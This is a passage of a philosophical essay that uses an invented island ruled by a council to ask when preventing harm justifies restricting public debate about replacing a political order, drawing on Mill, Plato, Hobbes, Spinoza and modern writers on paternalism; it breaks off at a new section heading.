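# When protection from harm justifies restricting public inquiry into alternatives to an existing order

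## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Governments have often restricted public discussion of whether they should govern. Some have made it a crime to defame the ruler, required printers to have licenses, or banned parties that wanted a different constitution. They usually justify these restrictions on grounds of safety, saying that open argument about replacing the government may lead to deadly disorder. Philosophers and judges have long disagreed about when, if ever, that reason is good enough.

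An existing order is the basic arrangement of who rules, by what right and under what rules. Inquiry into alternatives means publicly asking, studying or arguing whether a different basic arrangement would be better. This is narrower than political speech in general, which also includes complaints about policies within an order, such as a tax rate. A government may tolerate constant complaints about its policies while forbidding anyone to ask whether it should govern.

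Most people have a quick answer when the government is cruel or incompetent: it silences critics to hide its failures, and nobody is safer for it. The answer comes less quickly when the government really does protect people well. A good deal of the ordinary case for free speech rests on distrust of officials, who might turn any power of censorship on their opponents. As the philosopher Jeffrey Howard notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, arguments of that kind cannot explain why even a thoroughly trustworthy government ought to respect free speech. (People who rely on them deny that they owe such an explanation.)

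John Stuart Mill took up this harder version in *Considerations on Representative Government*. He grants, for the sake of argument, a despot who makes good laws, taxes lightly and appoints the best people, though he remarks that such a ruler would have to be almost all-seeing. Mill then supposes that the despot also allows a free press. Sooner or later, a majority turns against some measure. If the despot gives way, he becomes a constitutional king. If he refuses, he must either suppress the opposition or live with a lasting conflict that he will eventually lose. Mill meant this as an argument against good despots, but it also describes the problem as a well-meaning ruler would see it.

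### An invented island

The following case is invented, and deliberately simple. An island went through a famine and a civil war. A council took charge, ended the fighting and got food to everyone, and for some years it has governed competently and without cruelty. The island's law provides for a vote that could replace the council, though nobody has yet called one. The council's members believe that if people debate its replacement, the old factions will re-form and the war and the hunger will come back. They are sincere. Whether they are right is something neither they nor anyone else knows. Five acts come to their attention:

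1. An islander studies the constitutions of other countries, alone and at home.
2. A teacher holds a public seminar on whether another order would be better for the island.
3. A group campaigns to replace the council by lawful vote.
4. A writer publishes a pamphlet arguing that force against the council will one day be justified.
5. A speaker calls on a crowd to storm the council hall tonight.

Each act carries a greater danger of violence than the one before. A council worried mainly about its own position might rank them differently, because a lawful vote could remove it within a month and a pamphlet about "one day" probably won't. Act 4 is subversive advocacy, which means arguing that the existing order should be overthrown, by force if necessary, without calling for people to do it now. Act 5 is incitement, which is speech intended to produce immediate unlawful action and likely to do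 so.

Hardly anyone defends act 5. Mill thought that newspapers should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but that a speaker who says it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment. Howard, in *Freedom of Speech*, attributes the difference to time, since critics can answer a newspaper before anyone gets hurt but can't answer the speaker before the mob acts. The same difference applies between the pamphlet and the call to storm the hall, and American constitutional law now makes roughly the same distinction.

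The disagreement is over the other four. John Rawls, in a 1981 lecture that The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024) reproduces, listed three fixed points of free political speech: no crime of defaming the government, no censorship before publication except in special cases, and full protection for revolutionary doctrines. On that view, the council should not restrict anything up to and including the pamphlet. But Rawls took the list from American constitutional history and had in mind moderately well-governed democracies, whose institutions he thought subversive advocacy alone could not bring down. The institutions of an island a few years out of a civil war may not be that sturdy.

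One can also think that a speaker acts wrongly but that the authority would not be justified in stopping them. Howard (2026) separates these questions in *Setting Fire to Reason*. Speakers have moral duties that limit what they may say, but how the law should reflect those duties depends on the particular regulation and on the risk that a government will abuse it. So one could think the pamphleteer is reckless and still want the council to let the pamphlet circulate.

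### Whom the restriction protects

The council might want to stop the seminar for three different reasons. It might worry about the participants, who could leave frightened or with false beliefs about how safe they would be under another order. It might worry about everyone else, because participants who are convinced may later take up arms. Or it might worry about the order itself, which depends on respect and a habit of obedience that the seminar could weaken.

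T. M. Scanlon drew a similar line between the first two worries, in a passage quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. One kind of harm is that people come to hold false beliefs. The other is harm that results when someone's words convince people that an act is worth doing and they decide to do it. Concern about harm to the order lies behind the old crime of seditious libel, or defaming the government. According to The New York Review of Books, the US Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to intentionally publish "false, scandalous and malicious" reports about the president or members of Congress.

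A restriction is paternalistic in the strict sense only if it aims to prevent harm to the inquirer. Gerald Dworkin's definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, has three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because it believes the interference will make that person better off or keep them from harm. Helmet laws are the standard example. In *For Your Own Good*, Andre and Velasquez describe 3,000 bikers who protested in Los Angeles against a California helmet law whose supporters wanted to spare them serious injury. Breaking up the crowd in act 5 is not paternalistic in this sense, because the council is protecting the people inside the hall and would have the same reason to act if every member of the crowd were certain to get home unhurt.

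The difference matters because many people reject paternalism but accept preventing harm to others as a ground for restriction. Mill, as quoted by Andre and Velasquez, allowed society to use power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. A follower of Mill therefore needs only a short argument against a council that forbids private study to protect the reader's peace of mind, but a much longer one against a council that forbids a seminar to prevent a war.

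The seminar ban is hard to classify because the council is stopping the teacher, but may want to protect the audience. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, and it is still paternalistic because smokers who know the facts have consented to the risk. A ban on polluting the air is not paternalistic, because the people who breathe the air have not consented. The seminar ban resembles the cigarette ban if the seminar would harm its listeners, and the pollution ban if it would harm their neighbours.

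A civil war would harm both the islanders who want the debate and those who don't. The ban is paternalistic towards an islander who wants the debate and accepts the risk, but it protects a neighbour who wants no part of it against harm from other people. A council that speaks of protecting "the people from themselves" confuses these two justifications, and it will tend to answer objections to paternalism by pointing to the protection of others. Dworkin's word "only" is also a problem here, as he recognises, because a legislature can pass a law for paternalistic reasons even when other reasons were good enough to support it.

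Harm to the order needs the same analysis. An order cannot suffer, so its fall matters because of what would happen to the islanders afterwards. If the result would be famine, the council is talking about indirect harm to others. It should then be able to explain how a seminar would lead to distrust, distrust to collapse, and collapse to hunger, and say how likely each step is. If it can't, its remaining reason for the restriction looks a lot like an interest in staying in office.

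### How a ruler can restrict inquiry

The council can also choose between criminal penalties and prior restraint. Under a criminal penalty, islanders can read the pamphlet, but a court fines its author afterwards. Prior restraint stops the words before anyone hears them, for instance by requiring the council's licence for every pamphlet. According to The New York Review of Books, the dominant reading of the First Amendment for more than a century was that it ruled out only "previous restraint". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes still held that view in 1907, when he upheld the contempt conviction of an editor who had criticised a judge. Rawls treats the difference as less important, arguing that a law against seditious libel can itself work as a prior restraint, presumably because writers who expect prison don't publish.

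A party ban restricts an organisation rather than what people say. On the island, it would end the campaign in act 3 but leave each campaigner free to say whatever they liked.

Limits on who may ask, or where, range from trivial to severe. Rawls accepts rules about time and place so long as they bind everyone equally, because if everyone had an unlimited right to use public places, free speech would be less effective than before. Howard gives the example of noise curfews in residential streets, and contrasts them with a ban on a topic ("no discussion of the constitution") and a ban on a view ("no arguments against the council"). The ban on a view is the hardest to justify. Rules about who may speak are easy to underestimate. Mill imagined that the subjects of a good despot might speculate about pure theory if they stayed well away from practical politics, and that even under the mildest despot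 only people of established reputation could expect anyone in power to hear their suggestions. The equivalent on the island would be a seminar held inside the academy, by invitation.

Quiet omission needs no rule, as when schools don't teach other constitutions and the library never orders books about them. Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of interference, even though the person may be unaware of it. When the purpose is to improve what people believe, philosophers call this epistemic paternalism. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, places it on a scale that runs from telling people facts they never asked for to brainwashing and threats. Omission is gentle compared with prison, but it is hard to contest because there is no written rule to challenge and the reader in act 1 never learns which books are missing.

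The council's choice of tool affects whether it can justify the restriction. Howard argues that even when speech is harmful, a restriction must be both proportionate and necessary. To be proportionate, it must not place excessive burdens on the people it silences or on bystanders. It is unnecessary if arguing back would be enough to prevent the harm. One burden on bystanders is the chilling effect, where people stop saying things that the law was never meant to restrict. A vaguely worded law against act 4 could easily end act 2, since few teachers would risk a court case over whether their seminar is legal.

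### Authority, autonomy and legitimacy

Nothing so far explains why the council may tell anyone what to do. In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, Robert Paul Wolff (1970) defines authority as the right to command and distinguishes it from power, the ability to compel. A thief with a gun has power over the person he robs, whereas a government that sends a tax bill claims a right to the money. This is why people talk of cheating the government but not of cheating a thief.

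Expertise is also distinct from the right to direct others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgments (such as a doctor's diagnosis) are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives (such as a highway speed limit) are reasons to act. A council that ended a famine presumably knows a lot about grain, so the islanders have good reason to believe what it tells them on that subject. A right to decide what they may discuss requires a further argument.

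Autonomy is a person's standing and capacity to judge for themselves what to believe and do. Wolff compares the autonomous person to a mathematician, who accepts a colleague's result after following the proof, whereas people have to take an explorer's word about places they cannot see. Autonomous people can still follow orders, as when a passenger on a sinking ship obeys the captain after deciding that confusion would be worse. Wolff also grants that it is sometimes reasonable to hand over one's judgment, as patients do with a doctor, but he concludes that a person who keeps it can never recognise a state's commands as binding. One can use these distinctions without accepting that conclusion. Unlike Wolff's passenger, who can see the water coming in, an islander under the ban has only the council's word for the danger.

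"Legitimacy" has two senses. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when people believe in its right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this descriptive sense from a normative one, in which a regime is legitimate when its power or authority is in fact justified. The islanders' gratitude after the war gives the council plenty of legitimacy in Weber's sense, but it doesn't establish legitimate authority in the normative sense, which is a right to rule that gives subjects reason to comply.

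Thomas Hobbes thought a sovereign is legitimate for as long as it keeps its subjects safe. Bernard Williams also made security and stability the first political question, but he held that providing them is necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy, because a state must also justify how it provides them. Others object to domination, which is being subject to someone's power to interfere at will, even if that person is kind and never uses the power.

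### Why this ban is unlike others

A ban on questioning the order also covers debate about whether the ban itself is justified, because the order settles, among other things, who may ban what. An islander who says "the council has no right to forbid this seminar" is already discussing by what right the council rules. By contrast, the bikers in Los Angeles could protest against the helmet law while wearing helmets, and people who may not buy a drug can still publish articles calling the ban a mistake.

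The council could try to exempt that argument by permitting debate about whether seminars cause unrest while still forbidding debate about replacing the council. This would be a real concession, but the exemption is hard to keep small. The ban does more good than harm only if the order it protects is better than what the islanders could otherwise have. To judge that, someone has to compare the council with the alternatives, which is act 2 again. If another order would keep the peace equally well and let people talk, the islanders could have the same peace without the ban.

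How serious the problem is depends on which acts the council forbids. If it disperses the crowd in act 5, everyone is still free to argue afterward that it was wrong to. If it bans the pamphlet, people can still hold the seminar and run the campaign, but some public discussion is lost. Rawls, following the legal scholar Harry Kalven, observes that revolutionaries give reasons for revolt, so a government that suppresses their advocacy also suppresses public discussion of those reasons. If the council bans the seminar and the campaign too, people have almost nowhere left to make the case in public.

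This does not show that the ban is wrong. The council may be right that talk would restart the war, and a measure can be justified even when the people under it cannot check the justification. The council might also let a few judges or scholars review the ban in private on everyone's behalf. The islanders would then have to trust the reviewers and could not publicly ask whether an order in which someone else chose the reviewers would be better.

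## The welfare case: those who know better may close the question

The proposal to let a trusted few review the order in private is at least as old as Plato's *Laws*. In it, an Athenian visitor tells a Cretan and a Spartan that if their laws are reasonably good, one of the best is the law that forbids young men to ask which laws are right and which are wrong. Everyone must agree that the laws are good, because they came from God. An old man who notices a defect may mention it to a ruler or to someone his own age if no young man is present.

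The Athenian immediately uses the exception. The three speakers are old and alone, so he asks whether the lawgivers made a mistake in training citizens to endure pain but never to resist pleasure. Cleinias, the Cretan, tells him to go ahead, since there is no disgrace in finding out what is wrong. So none of them assumes that the laws are perfect. The rule depends on a view about who can safely hear of their faults.

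The *Republic* has a fuller account of the harm. Socrates wants to keep people away from argument about first principles until they are thirty, and he explains why with a story about an adopted child. The boy grows up among flatterers, then learns that the couple he has always obeyed are not his parents. He stops listening to them, but he hasn't found his real parents, so he follows the flatterers instead. Socrates thinks something similar happens to a young man who loses an argument about what is just. He drops the beliefs he grew up with long before he has found better ones. This may be the best reason anyone has given for closing the question to some people. It applies even if the questioner is intelligent and the old beliefs are false, as long as people lose their beliefs faster than they can find better ones.

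### An assembly before sunrise

In Book 12 of the Laws, Plato's city continues to study its laws, but in a closed assembly that meets every day between dawn and sunrise to discuss them and any good laws it hears of abroad. Its members are priests who have won honours for virtue, the ten oldest guardians of the law, and the present and former heads of education. Each brings a companion aged between thirty and forty, and takes the blame if the companion proves unworthy. The city also sends official observers abroad, men in their fifties with a good reputation, especially in war, to see how other people live and report back to the assembly. An observer who comes home much improved is honoured for the rest of his life and after his death.

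Someone who comes home corrupted, "pretending to be wise when he is not", may not talk to anyone, young or old. He can live as a private citizen if he obeys, but the penalty is death if he disobeys and a court convicts him of interfering with education and the laws.

This is a much better arrangement than a plain ban, because the assembly can find mistakes, copy other cities and train successors. The island's equivalent would be a council that sends scholars abroad and holds act 2, the seminar, in private. But Plato gives no test for telling a corrupted observer from one who has found a better constitution and says so bluntly, and the people best placed to judge the observer are those whose laws he would be criticising. Such an assembly could probably improve a city's laws, but it seems less likely to decide that different people should sit in it.

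### Gold, bread and certainty

In the *Republic*, Socrates also proposes to settle who should rule by persuading the citizens of a story, usually called the noble lie. In the story, they all grew inside the earth, which makes them brothers, and a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into their helpers, and iron or bronze into farmers and craftsmen. If gold parents have a bronze child, the rulers must move the child down. The story also includes an oracle's prophecy that the city will fall if someone of iron or bronze ever guards it.

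Anyone who believes this story has an answer to who rules and by what right, and a frightening reason not to try another. Socrates admits that the first generation would never accept the story, though their descendants might. He would like the rulers to believe it too, which would make them sincere but leave nobody who knew why the city told it or could notice when it stopped doing good.

Fyodor Dostoevsky gave a bleak version of the argument to a character he opposed. In *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells his brother a story in which Christ returns to earth in Seville during the Inquisition and the Grand Inquisitor has him arrested. The Inquisitor tells Christ that he made a cruel mistake by leaving people free to choose what to believe, because most are too weak for that freedom. They want bread, someone to take charge of their consciences, and a faith that everyone shares.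 He says the Church has given them these things, and that a few rulers bear the burden of knowing the truth so that millions can be happy.

Plato worried that young people would reason badly, whereas the Inquisitor claims that choosing hurts even people who choose well. Letting islanders who dislike constitutional debate stay at home would not satisfy him, because he thinks a belief comforts people only if everyone around them holds it. On his view, a single public seminar spoils the comfort even for those who never attend. Some people probably do feel this way. How many do, and how badly they would suffer, are factual questions, but the Inquisitor offers only his own opinion of mankind, and he has arranged things so that the people concerned can't correct him. The millions he means to keep happy must also never learn that he has stopped believing what he teaches them.

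### The argument from bad reasoning

Modern defenders of paternalism make their case in public and with evidence from psychology. In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly argues that people reason badly about how to get what they themselves want, and that neither care nor education will fix this. She concludes that governments should make some choices illegal. If someone is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, and he won't believe a warning, a bystander should grab his arm. Conly thinks the case for banning cigarettes is much the same. Americans have heard the warnings, but about 20 per cent of adults still smoked when she wrote, and most of them probably wished they didn't.

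Philosophers have tried to limit paternalism to involuntary acts, incompetent people or immediate dangers. Conly finds that none of these limits is clear, and concludes that the only real test is whether an intervention does people more good than harm.

If that is the only test, the argument for restricting cigarettes seems to extend easily to seminars, since islanders may underestimate the risk of civil war as smokers underestimate the risk of cancer. But Conly herself blocks the most important part of this extension. She points out that everyone shares these weaknesses in reasoning, so they give no group a claim to rule the others, and that any government passing her paternalistic laws must be democratically elected. Voters can hardly elect a government unless someone may tell them that a different one would be better. Her view therefore seems to require allowing act 3, the lawful campaign,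 and much of act 2.

Conly is otherwise not a strong supporter of free speech. In a *Journal of Free Speech Law* article excerpted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, she writes that nobody really wants speech to be free and that the real question is how to control it. But her argument there is about universities, which she says have the single goal of education, and she accepts that different values matter in a state.

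The psychological evidence doesn't all support the council, either. One common bias that Conly mentions is a tendency to accept the status quo whatever its merits. If bias justified interfering with how people think about their government, this one would be a reason to hold more seminars.

Conly would rather prosecute cigarette makers than smokers. Gerald Dworkin, reviewing *Against Autonomy*, imagines a manufacturer asking why he should go to prison for selling people something they want, and being told that his customers are poor decision makers. Dworkin doubts that this justifies criminal condemnation, which he would reserve for people who wrong others. The teacher in act 2 could make an even stronger complaint, since her students came to her to learn to make better decisions. Dworkin limits his objection to punishment, so a government could still inform people, impose taxes or require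 a permit.

### Improving what people believe

Epistemic paternalists want to improve people's beliefs and not just their behaviour, so their arguments apply more directly to the seminar than Conly's do. The philosopher Alvin Goldman began the current debate in 1991 with an example from American courts. Rules of evidence may keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury, even though the record is accurate, because jurors tend to give it too much weight. Goldman compares this to parents keeping dangerous toys away from children (quoted in Pritchard, 2013, *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*).

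Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, explains why it isn't enough to offer people help they can refuse. People are biased and overestimate how well they reason, so they can see why everyone else should accept advice but not why they should accept it themselves. As a result, the people who most need help will turn it down.

His definition has three conditions, which Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, goes through in turn:

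- **Interference.** The paternalist limits someone's freedom to conduct an inquiry as they see fit.
- **No consultation.** The paternalist doesn't ask them about it, or disregards what they are known to want.
- **Improvement.** The purpose is to make them better off in what they believe or understand.

Only the purpose counts for the third condition, so an interference that leaves people more confused is still epistemic paternalism, though probably not justified.

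Ahlstrom-Vij offers two further conditions for justifying an interference, which Joly Chock and Matheson apply to the jury in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*. The reasons for improving people's beliefs must not conflict with moral or practical reasons, and the evidence must make it highly likely that everyone affected will benefit. The jury rules meet these conditions because a more accurate verdict is also a fairer one. It is hard to see how a ban on the seminar could meet them. The teacher would lose her freedom to teach, which is a moral reason against the ban, and the council would have to show that even the most careful student would very likely end up with better beliefs by missing the class. Ahlstrom-Vij presents the two conditions as jointly sufficient, not as necessary, so a ban that fails them might still be right, but it would need some other defence.

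Ahlstrom-Vij himself doesn't claim much more for the theory. *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, by Bullock, quotes a passage in which he imagines a government that controls the news and the schools so completely that it can remove every misleading claim and impose the best scientific methods. The citizens might learn a great deal, but he says there could still be very strong reasons to hesitate about giving any government that much control.

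### Government by the ablest

Political meritocrats, who think that the ablest people should govern and that elections are a poor way to find them, have actual governments in mind. In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel Bell defends a system that chooses top leaders by examination and by their record in lower posts, with elections only at the local level. He argues that most voters know little about policy and have no strong reason to consider people who can't vote, such as future generations. Yet Bell doesn't infer that citizens should stop discussing the system. He worries that a meritocracy will become corrupt and rigid, favours more freedom of speech than China now allows, and suggests that the system's leaders may eventually need a referendum to show that people accept it.

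Singapore's leaders kept national elections but took a harder line on speech. Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister from 1959 to 1990, told the International Press Institute in 1971 that freedom of the press had to come second to the country's integrity and the purposes of its elected government. When the novelist Catherine Lim criticised the government's style in newspaper articles in 1994, Lee's successor, Goh Chok Tong, answered that people who wanted to set the political agenda should enter politics. This resembles Plato's rule, except that critics must belong to a party rather than be old. It also put a novelist's newspaper column out of bounds while opposition parties could lawfully campaign to replace the government, which would seem the greater threat.

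Singapore became rich and safe under these rules, and people who favour government by the able often cite it. It is hard to tell what the limits on comment contributed, because Singapore also had an unusually honest civil service and a government that had to face voters every few years, though the same party has won every general election since 1959.

### What the guardians would have to know

None of these modern writers quite gives the council a right to stop public discussion of its own replacement. The council might try to extend their arguments, but Goldman's would be difficult to use. In a passage quoted in Bernal and Axtell's *Epistemic Paternalism* (2020), he says that paternalism by the state is quite different from paternalism by isolated individuals, and that history gives reasons to be very cautious about state control of information. Joly Chock and Matheson report his list of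 what to examine when someone controls a channel of communication: who the controller is, who the speakers are, how the controller selects among them, what the audience is like, and whether people can learn about the topic elsewhere.

A courtroom does well on this list. The judge has no stake in the verdict, the rules of selection are public, and jurors can read whatever they like after the trial. The council does badly on nearly every item. It would control a debate about itself, many of the speakers want to replace it, and an effective ban would close the other channels too.

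Goldman also requires good grounds for thinking that the controller is an expert. Croce argues that this is still not enough, giving the example of a distinguished mathematician who tells a student to work through a solved problem as if it were open. A week later she sees him working on it, forgets her advice and tells him the answer. She is an expert, but she ruins the exercise because she pays no attention to what he needs. A council could likewise be expert in constitutions and still misjudge how a seminar would affect its participants.

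Bullock raises a more general objection, asking why interfering with people to improve their beliefs is justified at all. If the answer is that better beliefs improve people's lives, then wellbeing is the real goal, and the theory doesn't rule out making people's beliefs worse when that would serve it. Her examples are governments that exaggerate the dangers of drugs and doctors who prescribe sugar pills. The alternative is that knowledge is valuable even when it benefits no one, but then its value seems too small to outweigh a person's right to decide. Bullock imagines someone who secretly plays physics lectures to a sleeper with no interest in quantum mechanics. The sleeper would be right to be angry, despite having learned some physics.

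If the council says that banning the seminar will leave islanders better informed, it is in the same position as the person with the physics lectures. If it says they will be happier, it has no principled objection to telling them the story of gold and bronze. It would still have to show that they will be happier, and Mill replied that an opinion's usefulness is as open to dispute as its truth. Croce answers Bullock by questioning her account of autonomy, but Bernal and Axtell report that his defence covers only a limited range of cases.

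Hrishikesh Joshi, in *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers* (2025), sets autonomy aside and asks only whether the paternalist can succeed in improving people's beliefs. His example is a murder mystery. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green and wants Peacock to know it too. He doesn't tell her that Scarlett, Green's former wife, left the house that evening, because he expects her to blame Scarlett. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth is the murderer. But she also knew, as Mustard did not, that Scarlett worked in insurance and had gambling debts. If Mustard had told her that Scarlett left the house, she would have realised that Scarlett was involved in Wadsworth's insurance fraud.

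Joshi concludes that a paternalist needs unusually good knowledge, both of the truth about the matter in hand and of what else their audience knows, because the same evidence can bear on questions the paternalist never considered. Experts rarely have such knowledge on matters of policy, because expertise is narrow and policy questions involve many fields. Joshi accepts the jury rules because the verdict matters far more than anything else the jurors might have learned, and the restriction ends with the trial.

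A ban on discussing the basic order is nearly the opposite case. It has no natural end, and the evidence it removes bears on almost everything. Islanders who can't compare their council with other governments will also find it harder to judge whether their courts are fair or their food reserves are adequate. Joshi assumes that people are generally competent at seeing what evidence shows, and someone impressed by Conly's examples might deny this. But many of Conly's examples concern people who know the facts about smoking or debt and fail to act on them, so they are weaker evidence that people can't follow an argument about constitutions.

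In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl made the broadest case against rule by those who know best, which he called guardianship and considered democracy's most serious rival. Guardians would need to know both what is good for people and how to achieve it, and Dahl denied that there is any science of what is good for people. Important political decisions require trade-offs between goods under uncertainty, and people who agree about every probability can still disagree about which risks to take. Guardians would also have to want what is good for everyone, even after years in power.

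A defender can answer, as the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued, that people often do better by following someone who judges better than they do. Dahl accepted consulting experts, but he thought that a patient who follows a doctor's advice has delegated a decision and can take it back, whereas the subjects of guardians have given up control for good. The islanders may have been right to trust the council after the war. While they can still discuss replacing it, their trust is like the patient's. If the council closes that discussion, they can no longer find out together whether they would renew that trust.

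Karl Popper went further than Dahl. According to the textbook chapter *The Open Society*, he claimed that societies run by elites who think they know better always end up as repressive tyrannies. No one has shown that this always happens, and the case against the council doesn't depend on it.

### Verdicts on the five acts

Plato's assembly engages in Act 1, private study, every morning, so Plato could hardly object to it in a mature reader, though he would presumably keep the books from a twenty-year-old. The Inquisitor would burn the books. Conly and the epistemic paternalists have no good reason to interfere with someone reading alone at home, unless the reader is a child.

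They disagree more about the seminar in act 2. Plato would hold it in private and choose who attends. The epistemic paternalists could support a curriculum that leaves out bad history, but their own conditions don't allow the council to close the class. Singapore's leaders might ask the teacher to join a political party before teaching it.

Conly's argument requires something like the campaign in act 3, and Singapore permits it. Bell would not let a rival party compete for the top posts, but his referendum would put the same question to the people in another form. Plato and the Inquisitor would forbid the campaign because they think ordinary people can't judge the matter well or can't bear to judge it. The welfare case has less evidence for this claim than for any of its others.

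Plato and the Inquisitor would ban the pamphlet in act 4 as well. For the modern writers, the best reason to stop it is that its readers might take up arms and endanger other people. The same reason applies to the call to storm the hall in act 5. A council that gives this reason claims to know what the pamphlet's readers will do, rather than what is good for them.

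## The security case: civil peace and a shared creed

A council that bans a pamphlet because its readers might take up arms can justify the ban without being wise, as long as it keeps the peace and is right that the peace is in danger. Thomas Hobbes built a theory of government on roughly that basis. He left England for Paris in 1640, as the quarrel between the king and Parliament was heading for war, and published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the victors beheaded the king.

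### Why the peacekeeper must judge doctrines

In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes argues that people set up a sovereign, either one person or an assembly, so that they can live in peace. Because whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means, the sovereign may judge what endangers the peace and act before trouble starts. Because what people do depends on what they think, the sovereign also has the right to decide which doctrines are good or bad for peace, who may address crowds and how far they may go, and who examines books before publication.

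Hobbes seems to move too quickly from controlling actions to controlling opinions. Many opinions never lead to action, and the same opinion can lead one man to write a letter and another to buy a gun. But Hobbes cares less about which doctrines are dangerous than about who decides which ones are. He says that if a subject accuses the sovereign of breaking an agreement and someone else denies it, nobody has the authority to decide between them, and they are back to fighting. The same would apply to a dispute about a doctrine. When the island's teacher says that her seminar is harmless and the council says it isn't, Hobbes's view implies that somebody must make the final decision, and that it should be whoever commands the army.

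Some dangerous doctrines might be true. Hobbes denies this. He grants that only truth should count in matters of doctrine, but he thinks a doctrine that threatens peace cannot be true, since the law of nature commands peace. His view is hard to accept, because the claim that the island would be better off with an elected assembly could be true and still start a riot.

His other, better answer is that if a new truth sets people fighting, they were never at peace and had only stopped fighting because they were afraid of each other. He blames careless rulers, who let false doctrines take hold until the truth gave offence. An opponent could conclude instead that if the old factions would go to war over a pamphlet, the ban has only postponed the war, and the council still has to deal with whatever they are angry about.

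### Protection for a mediocre order

Hobbes concedes that subjects may suffer from their rulers' passions, but he argues that the worst any government does to its people in general is "scarce sensible" next to a civil war. He thinks people miss this because self-love makes every small tax look like an outrage, and they can't foresee the misery that the taxes prevent.

Unlike those who defend rule by people who know best, Hobbes would protect a government even if it governed badly. Suppose the island's council delivers grain late, gives jobs to relatives and doesn't know what to do about the harbour. Plato's Athenian recommended his ban on questions only where the laws were reasonably good, so his argument would give this council little support. Hobbes would still protect it, because he thinks a poor government is far better than a war.

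In chapter 29, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes says that once a sovereign has lost a war for good, its subjects may seek protection wherever they can find it, and must then support whoever provides it. A defeated assembly also loses its claim to rule, though a defeated king keeps his. So if the crowd in act 5 took the hall and held it, Hobbes would condemn the rebellion but then support restricting seminars about bringing back the council, to protect the rebels' rule.

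Hobbes also compares every government with war, whereas the people at the seminar want to compare one government with another. He would reply that nobody can change governments without a war. That was reasonable to think in 1651, but the island's law provides for a vote. In chapter 19, Hobbes says that elective kings are not sovereigns, only ministers of those who hold the sovereign power. If the islanders can vote the council out, they seem to be the sovereign, and the council would need their permission to close the question.

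### Greek books and rich neighbours

Two of the dangers in chapter 29 come from knowing about other kinds of government. One is the example of neighbouring states. The Israelites asked the prophet Samuel for a king because the nations around them had kings. In the smaller Greek cities, one party wanted to copy Sparta and another Athens, and they quarrelled constantly. Hobbes had no doubt that many Englishmen welcomed the troubles of the 1640s because they saw how rich the Dutch had become and thought England could do the same just by changing its government.

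The other danger is Greek and Roman histories, whose effect Hobbes compares to the bite of a mad dog. In his account, young men enjoy the battles and credit the victories to popular government, overlooking how often those cities fell into civil war. They learn that killing a king is honourable if they first call him a tyrant. They also come to believe that people in a democracy are free and that a monarch's subjects are slaves, though Hobbes says that people who live in democracies do not find this to be true.

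Yet Hobbes objects to letting people read the books publicly without "discreet masters" to correct the impression they leave; he doesn't ask for the books to be destroyed. He had published his own translation of Thucydides in 1629, so he presumably thought the Greeks safe to read with proper guidance. As he describes them, the young men go wrong because they have read too little. They have missed the civil wars and haven't asked anyone who lives in a republic what it is like, and good teaching could correct both mistakes.

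Awkwardly for Hobbes, the same chapter recounts how the Athenians once made it a capital crime to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis. Solon had to pretend to be mad and put the proposal to a crowd in verse. Otherwise, Hobbes says, Athens would have had an enemy permanently at its gates. He tells the story to show what happens when a sovereign restricts its own power, and a follower could say that the sovereign should keep the power to lift its bans. But the Athenian people could presumably have repealed their law whenever they liked. They needed someone to tell them that they should, and anyone sane who tried would have been risking his life.

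### What Spinoza would leave free

Baruch Spinoza started from premises close to Hobbes's but justified much less restriction. His *Theological-Political Treatise* was published in Amsterdam in 1670, but the publisher put "Hamburg" on the title page as a precaution because the book broke Dutch censorship laws. Spinoza's thesis, also given on the title page, is that a republic can allow freedom to philosophise without endangering its peace, and would destroy that peace by refusing it.

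Spinoza makes the political argument in chapter 20. When people form a state, they give up the right to act on their own judgement, because nobody could live among neighbours who all did as they thought best. They keep the right to judge, which they couldn't give away. Spinoza compares the state to a meeting whose members seldom all agree, but where even those who voted against a plan help carry it out. In the same way, a citizen can obey a law while thinking it foolish and saying so.

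From this he concludes that the seditious opinions are those a person cannot hold without going back on the agreement to obey, such as that the supreme power has no right over them or that nobody need keep a promise. The state may act against these opinions because of what they commit people to doing, but it must leave the rest alone. Someone who shows that a law is unreasonable, submits the case to those who can repeal it and keeps the law in the meantime has done the state a service, but anyone who uses the same complaint to stir up hatred of the magistrates, or tries to get rid of the law without their consent, is a rebel.

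In chapter 18, Spinoza advises peoples to keep the form of government they have, citing the English, who executed their king and ended up under Cromwell. He shared much of Hobbes's fear of civil disorder but rejected his remedy of controlling opinion. He thought laws against opinions lead people to say one thing and think another, which destroys the trust a state depends on. He also thought such laws provoke honourable people without restraining scoundrels. These are predictions that a few examples from Dutch history can't establish.

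Spinoza's distinction is also less sharp than it looks. An islander who says "the council has no right to forbid this seminar" denies the council one right and accepts the rest, so Spinoza should let her speak, but a nervous council could easily take her to be denying all of them. Spinoza also protects only argument that appeals to reason and not to anger or hatred, so a censor can usually justify banning a speech he dislikes by finding some anger in it.

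### A society is not a debating club

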